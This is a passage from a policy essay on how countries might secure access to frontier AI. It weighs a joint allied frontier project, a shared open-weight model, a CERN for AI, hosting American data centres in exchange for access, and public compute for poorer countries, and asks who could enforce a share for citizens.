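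Domestic ownership would also recover only part of the lost tax. In an earlier example, a worker's job brought the government 25,000 a year until her employer replaced her with a foreign AI service that cost 10,000. If a domestic company sold that service and made a profit of 3,000, a 25% profit tax would raise 750. If the company had no competitors, charged 50,000 and made a profit of 40,000, the tax would raise 10,000. That would be a substantial gain, but the money would come from one company, so the government would have a reason to protect the company's monopoly.

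Moving data home can even weaken citizens. A foreign company may refuse a repressive government's request for a journalist's messages, but if the messages are in a state data centre, the police don't need to ask a foreign company. Tanner and colleagues warn, for similar reasons, that sovereign AI can become a tool of "digital authoritarianism". In countries where independent courts can stop the police, moving data home protects people from foreign surveillance with less risk of exposing them to their own government.

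Who may use and supervise a system therefore matters as much to citizens as who owns it. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes a supervisory body for each site made up of the European Commission and the governments that fund the site, so voters would have influence only through the Commission and those governments. The Cape Town project will instead give computing time to universities, with a target of about 300 users at five or more institutions by its third year. Researchers there could check a government's AI system without asking the ministry for access, although $4.2 million won't buy enough compute to test the largest models. A government with a gigafactory could reserve by law a fixed share of its computing time for universities, courts and the press, so that ministers couldn't withdraw it from critics.

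## What would sharing or hosting compute change?

National programmes usually produce a modest system that still needs American chips. Countries could get more by pooling their money, or by offering American companies land and electricity in return for access to the best models. Poorer countries can do little of this and would have to rely on public or donated compute.

### A joint frontier project

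The most ambitious proposal is for allied democracies to build a frontier model of their own. In *The Moonshot*, written within days of the June order against Anthropic, Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. He assumes that the best AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage and that allies can't rely on Washington to share it. On those assumptions, a country without its own frontier system is at the mercy of those who have one.

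| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, grants to host regions and other payments to limit opposition at home | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of firms such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
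| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with programming at first | $3 billion |

Leicht calls these figures informed guesses, and some are loose. He expects about 150 senior researchers to be paid $5–8 million a year each, which comes to less than $5 billion over four years, yet he budgets $10 billion for them. Chips make up more than half the total, so an error in their price would affect it far more. Each year, the project would cost its likely founding members, the EU, Canada and Australia, about 0.5% of their combined annual output of roughly $25 trillion.

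A company would run the project, with founders chosen for their record in research. Governments would supply most of the money and own the shares, much as European states did with the aircraft maker Airbus. Each would appoint a senior official to deal with the company. A government that left early would lose its stake, which would give each member a reason to stay. Countries outside the core group could pay for guaranteed access one level below that of members, but they would have no vote.

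The plan's weakest point is getting the chips. Leicht doubts that the United States would ban foreigners from using frontier models and still sell them the hardware to build one. He answers that members would threaten to withhold their own semiconductor supplies, which would hurt Nvidia and lead it to lobby for the project. But that would use up most of the coalition's leverage, so if the project failed, members would have little left to secure access to American models.

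The coalition would also need American knowledge. Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, so hiring from the leading companies is partly a legal way to copy their methods. Leicht expects this to work less well as companies share less information internally. AI agents already do much of the programming at those companies, and the project would be slower without comparable agents.

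Leicht thinks the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if things went well. In that time, Washington could offer individual members a better deal, and voters might turn against AI altogether. A finished model would stay at the frontier for perhaps three months, so the spending would have to continue. Leicht would then let governments push their own companies to use the model. He normally opposes such pressure, but he makes an exception here because this model would be as good as the American ones.

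Leicht himself doesn't expect governments to try. guywj calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on sovereign AI, but worries that it is inadvertently a case for doing nothing. Others are less pessimistic about joint development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a multinational partnership because mid-sized economies can't overcome American and Chinese concentration alone.

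The larger problem is that the plan would work only in a narrow range of circumstances. The US government has to be unreliable enough for allies to spend $500 billion on an alternative to American models, yet willing to let them buy 3 million American chips. Leicht's best argument that this could happen is that American officials might not take the project seriously until it is too late to stop it.

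### A shared model behind the frontier

A model that only has to stay close to the frontier would be much cheaper than one at the frontier. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want middle powers to pay jointly for an open-weight model "one or two tiers" behind the best. Customers could switch to it if American companies raised prices or the US government rationed access. In normal times, it would keep the market competitive even if few people used it.

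They call the project "probably affordable" but don't give a price. They point out that China has models close to the frontier even though private investors there put little into AI in 2025. That comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because the private investment figure leaves out much of the Chinese state's funding, as Brookings notes.

The plan for a "CERN for AI" is a better guide to the cost. It is named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), estimates that the institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. At the upper end, this is about a ninth of what Leicht's project would cost per year. The institution would be a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that lets the EU and its partners run a common body. Members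 would have different levels of access to sensitive technology.

The two plans have different aims. The Centre for Future Generations wants public researchers to work out how to make advanced AI trustworthy, which it thinks Europe can't leave to foreign companies. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say the Centre's institution would publish its early models but stop as its models became more capable, whereas they would keep publishing. An open model is better insurance for users, but criminals and foreign competitors get it too.

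At least two people behind the CERN plan have since become less confident. Daan Juijn, its corresponding author, later co-wrote Europe 2031. He told Science|Business, in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), that Europe should assume it has lost the competition in today's large language models. Another co-author, commenting under Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, no longer favours a publicly funded attempt to compete at the frontier and is also sceptical of relying on open models. A second commenter found the essay inconsistent, arguing that if models are becoming cheap and interchangeable, Europe should avoid making them and support companies that use them. That would be right if competition were certain to last, but the shared model is meant for the case in which it doesn't.

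Leicht raises a more serious objection, that a shared model would be a waste whether or not Washington restricts access to frontier models. If it does and the frontier matters, a model that is slightly behind won't help, and if it doesn't, countries can import something better. This argument leaves out the cases in between, such as a six-month cut-off, or one that affects hospitals and tax offices, where an older model would handle most tasks.

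Leicht is more persuasive about whether a follower could keep up. Followers learn by studying the best models and training on their answers. If only the US government and a few chosen companies had access to those models, followers could no longer do this. American opposition is also likely because, as Leicht pointed out in an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, a free model four months behind would leave American companies only four months to sell each new model.

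A cheaper option is to prepare to build a model without building it yet, which Lawfare calls "AI latency". A country or group would keep open-weight models, shared compute, data and trained people ready, and agree beforehand what kind of disruption would start the work. The risk is the delay before the model is ready. South Korea's A.X K1 took about 73 days to train after its team had assembled the chips, data and staff.

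In June 2026 the EU chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a shared open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model* (2026) reports that entrants had to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters. That minimum is about a seventh of Kimi K3's size. The prize is up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year, according to a company blog post, Pokee AI's *Europe Names Its Frontier AI Champion* (2026).

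The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that such initiatives fall far short of a real CERN for AI, which would be a single pan-European research centre. The prize also covers training the model but not running it day to day. If access to foreign AI were cut off, hospitals and companies in 27 countries would need far more compute to run the model than the consortium needed to train it.

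### Data centres in exchange for access

Hosting is the option that Leicht, Davidson and Europe 2031 all support. A country gives an American company a site, electricity and quick permits, and the company builds a data centre there. In return, the company promises the country access to its best models. Leicht would put this into framework agreements that governments negotiate with developers. These would set out what the state itself receives and guarantee minimum terms for private customers.

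How much a host country can ask for depends on what its offer is worth. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the initial cost and sell at similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference. Delays make the most difference. A one-year delay costs the owner of an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million.

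A government that can connect a site to the grid quickly therefore has something valuable to trade. The researchers estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. These estimates are judgements based on a limited number of projects, and they don't account for the war with Iran, in which two Amazon data centres in the Emirates were hit in March 2026. In the model's long-war scenario, the Emirates fall from first place to sixth.

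Hosts can also give too much away. India offers foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. This gives up tax revenue, one of the main benefits a host can be sure of. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think faster approval would attract investors at a lower cost.

#### What each side loses by breaking the deal

Suppose a country hosts one gigawatt of compute for an American developer, which promises that local customers will get each new model on the same day as Americans. The site could earn close to $2 billion a month when new, based on the figures in *The Compute Coalition*. It would have cost around $50 billion to build at Leicht's prices.

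| Who breaks the deal | What it risks losing | What the other side loses |
|---|---|---|
| The company withholds a new model | Local sales, and possibly the site | Equal access |
| The US government orders the company to withhold it | Allies' trust and some of its companies' capacity | Equal access |
| The host cuts the power or seizes the site | Taxes, future chips and investment, and any local services that run there | Up to $2 billion a month, and possibly the machines |

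The company has good reason to keep its word, because it can't quickly move a building full of chips or, while compute is scarce, easily rent a replacement. Juijn told Schaefer that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American data centres, but only if they were in Europe. Such a threat would also work much faster than a chip embargo, because a host that loses access can disconnect a site the same day.

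Davidson adds, in his newsletter for Forethought, that foreign sites would help AI companies stand up to their own government. But a Commerce Department ban would override the company's promise, and if the host retaliated, the company's shareholders would bear most of the loss. American officials might accept that loss for security, especially if the site held a small part of America's total compute.

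Export controls also weaken the host over time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace chips every four years, so a host that breaks the deal keeps chips that are losing value and may be unable to get more. Washington can control how the host uses the chips it already has by threatening to withhold the next shipment. The Arab Gulf States Institute says the United States may require Humain, a Saudi AI company, to drop Chinese customers if it wants to keep buying American hardware. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats lasting American leverage over the Gulf partnerships as a condition of their success.

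Seizing the machines wouldn't give the host the model, because the developer can keep the weights encrypted or delete them remotely. Even a working copy would fall behind without updates. The host could try to run an open-weight model on the captured chips, but it might struggle to operate them without the owner's software. Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* describes seizure as strategic suicide in ordinary times and treats it as a last resort for a severe conflict between the United States and China, in which control of two million advanced chips might affect the outcome.

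A host's leverage also depends on what its data centres are used for. The Arab Gulf States Institute observes that the work of answering users' questions is easy to move to another data centre. Training a frontier model is harder to move because it needs many current chips in one place. A host that could interrupt training would have more leverage, but a developer that expected interruptions would train at home. Some sites also generate their own electricity from gas, so disconnecting them from the grid wouldn't stop them.

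A host country's threat to cut power to the data centers is most believable after Washington has completely cut off its access to AI, when the host has little left to lose. The threat is much less believable if Washington only delays new models by three months, because the host would be giving up taxes, future chips and its remaining AI services over a fairly small harm.

#### How much compute a host would need

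Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large compute hosts to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm by taking it offline. Leicht's benchmark is about 5%, the share of the world's oil that a major oil power produced in the 2010s.

A one-gigawatt site would have been about 3% of the world's AI capacity at the start of 2026. If capacity grows as Europe 2031 forecasts, the same site will be less than 0.3% by 2031. A host would have to keep building to keep its leverage, and would need American chips each time.

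The Emirates come closest to the benchmark. Their deal with Washington includes a planned five-gigawatt campus and an import quota of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the state-backed company G42, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. G42 keeps 20% for its own use. Before Iran's attacks, Leicht estimated that the country might reach 5–10% of world supply if everything went well.

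Malaysia's position is more typical. Firmus, an Australian company, agreed in 2026 to supply OpenAI with compute from two Malaysian data centres, according to DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity* (2026). Both companies are foreign, and hosting the data centres in Malaysia does not by itself give local customers a right to OpenAI's models. Under the November export rule, Firmus would presumably need an American licence to send more advanced chips there.

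#### Davidson's kill switches

Davidson goes further, with an idea he credits to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Countries that supply the United States with chips would demand "kill switches" on American data centres, including those in America, which would let them destroy the data centres if Washington later withdrew access to AI. The switches are meant to address the risk that the United States will have less reason to keep its promises once it no longer needs its allies' chips.

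Washington seems unlikely to agree. The switches would let foreigners destroy some of its most valuable property, and a hacker or a false alarm might set them off. Allies would also have only one punishment, an enormous one, for every breach, so they would probably leave small breaches unpunished. Davidson describes the switches as a measure for a much later stage, when governments have understood how much is at stake. A host country could take the milder step of cutting power to a site on its own territory, which it can reverse.

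### Is more American infrastructure the answer?

Europe 2031 is a scenario about dependence on America, yet its first recommendation is to build data centres with American companies. A commenter on Sarah Weiler's response to the scenario calls this its central incoherence. The scenario proposes tens of gigawatts of data-centre capacity on European soil, under European jurisdiction and with guaranteed access to frontier models.

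Frederike Kaltheuner makes the fullest criticism in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, starting with the size of the project. She estimates that the target of 15% of world compute by 2031 means 55 gigawatts, compared with about 2 today. Running constantly, that would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. To attract so many scarce chips, Europe would have to offer tax breaks, looser environmental rules or priority on the grid.

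She also argues that Europe's own industrial AI would need far less compute than this. Most of the capacity would run American models on American clouds, which she compares to "a quickly depreciating factory for someone else's cars". Europeans would gain only what was left after those companies had set their prices. If AI spread slowly, or cheaper models proved good enough, Europe would have made these concessions for little benefit.

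Kaltheuner also argues that the scenario's own events show that its guarantees would fail. In its 2029 episode, Washington halves Europe's allocation as a routine response to scarcity, and no contract prevents it. This objection is only partly fair, because in that episode Europe has failed to build up its compute and has roughly 5–8% of the world total. With 15%, it could retaliate by shutting down its sites. On Europe 2031's figures, the United States would then host about 61%, so if American companies ran all of Europe's sites, a shutdown would deprive them of about a fifth of the combined US and European capacity. Washington would find that hard to ignore, though Europe's own AI services would stop too.

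Her point that the plan sets allies against each other is also weaker than it looks. Chip supply is limited, so a gigawatt of compute in Portugal is one that Canada or Japan can't have, but Europe 2031 projects that about nine of Europe's ten extra percentage points would come from the United States. That raises the question of why American companies and officials would allow this, knowing it would give Europe leverage over them.

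Juijn told Science|Business that he would prefer European owners and sustainable power, but that there is no longer enough time for this. Under his plan, Europe would use American builders while its own cloud industry grew. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, quoted by Schaefer, thinks that public money spent this way would buy "a false sense of security". He would spend it on lithography, chip packaging and specialised models instead. The European Commission also doubts that American "sovereign" clouds solve the problem.

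The disagreement depends partly on who pays for the sites. If American companies do, they bear most of the loss when demand is lower than expected, and Europe gets some leverage and tax revenue at little cost. European governments that finance the sites put that risk on taxpayers in return for guarantees that the US government can override. Juijn and colleagues call for both public and private capital but don't say how they would divide the risk.

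### Public compute for poorer countries

Most poorer countries have little to offer the United States in return for access to AI. They are more at risk of never being able to afford much AI than of being cut off from it. The World Economic Forum (2026) estimates that the United States and China account for around 65% of global AI investment, and argues that other economies need new ways to get infrastructure, beyond racing to build the largest data centres.

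India has the largest national scheme of this kind. By early 2026 its government had made about 38,000 AI chips available to start-ups, researchers and public bodies at subsidised prices. If each chip needs about as much power as an H100, together they use a little over 50 megawatts, or under 0.2% of the world's AI capacity then. Smaller countries have far less. The $4.2 million cost of the centre in Cape Town could cover about 45 Blackwell-class chips at the prices in Leicht's budget.

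Countries could work through regional bodies to share the cost of machines that none of them could fully use alone. EuroHPC JU does this in Europe, but it relies on governments that can afford to contribute. A global scheme would need donors. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power.

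If the fund spent everything on compute, it could buy about 30,000 Blackwell-class chips at Leicht's prices, which would draw about 60 megawatts. Those chips could train about twenty models like South Korea's A.X K1 at the same time, so they could do a lot for local languages, medicine and farming. They would be far too few to run AI for the billions of people in those countries.

Donated credits for an American cloud are easy to hand out and need no local engineers, but an order like the one in June could make them worthless. Machines on the recipient's territory are safer, but they need reliable electricity and trained staff. They also need replacing after a few years, so the recipient will then have to ask the donor for more.

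In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) distinguishes the ability to use AI from the capacity to produce it, and argues that power lies in the capacity to produce it. Public compute on this scale mainly helps a country use AI. It could make the country's researchers more capable and its public services better without giving its government anything an AI power needs.

### Who could enforce a share?

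Each arrangement gives somebody a right to use AI, and it is seldom the ordinary citizen.

| Arrangement | Who would hold the access | What citizens could do |
|---|---|---|
| Joint frontier project | Member governments, as shareholders | Press parliament to set conditions before it pays |
| Shared open-weight model | Anyone who can afford to run it | Use it without permission |
| CERN for AI, once it stops publishing models | The institution and its members | Vote for the governments that supervise it |
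| Hosting in exchange for access | Whoever signed the contract, usually a government or company | Oppose or delay the site before construction |
| Public compute | The ministry, agency or university that allocates time | Apply for time, and appeal if the law allows it |

The open-weight model gives citizens the most secure right, because nobody can withdraw it. The joint project could give them more money, because if it succeeded, governments would own a valuable company and could pay its dividends into pensions or a public fund. Voters would have to secure those payments in advance, since a government funded by the company's profits would depend less on their taxes, which would leave them with less leverage over it.

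Free access to AI doesn't restore the bargaining power of people whom AI has replaced. Weiler suspects that the important conflict may be between a few very powerful companies and everyone else, rather than between countries. Guaranteed access for a government would do little about that conflict.

Hosting gives residents one real source of leverage, the power to delay a project. Opposition to data centres has already led legislators in several American states to propose blocking them. If a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site $550 million, a town that can hold up a permit has a strong bargaining position. Europe 2031 calls for "radically streamlined permitting", which would take that power from residents. The national government could then offer the developer faster approval and keep whatever it got in return.

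A parliament could pass a law reserving part of a data center's computing capacity for universities, courts, hospitals and the press. Reserving 5% of a 100-megawatt site would cost its owner about $10 million a month in lost sales. The owner's gain from getting approval a year sooner would cover that loss for about four and a half years. If the law let those users sue when they didn't receive their share, ministers couldn't quietly trade it away in the next negotiation with Washington.
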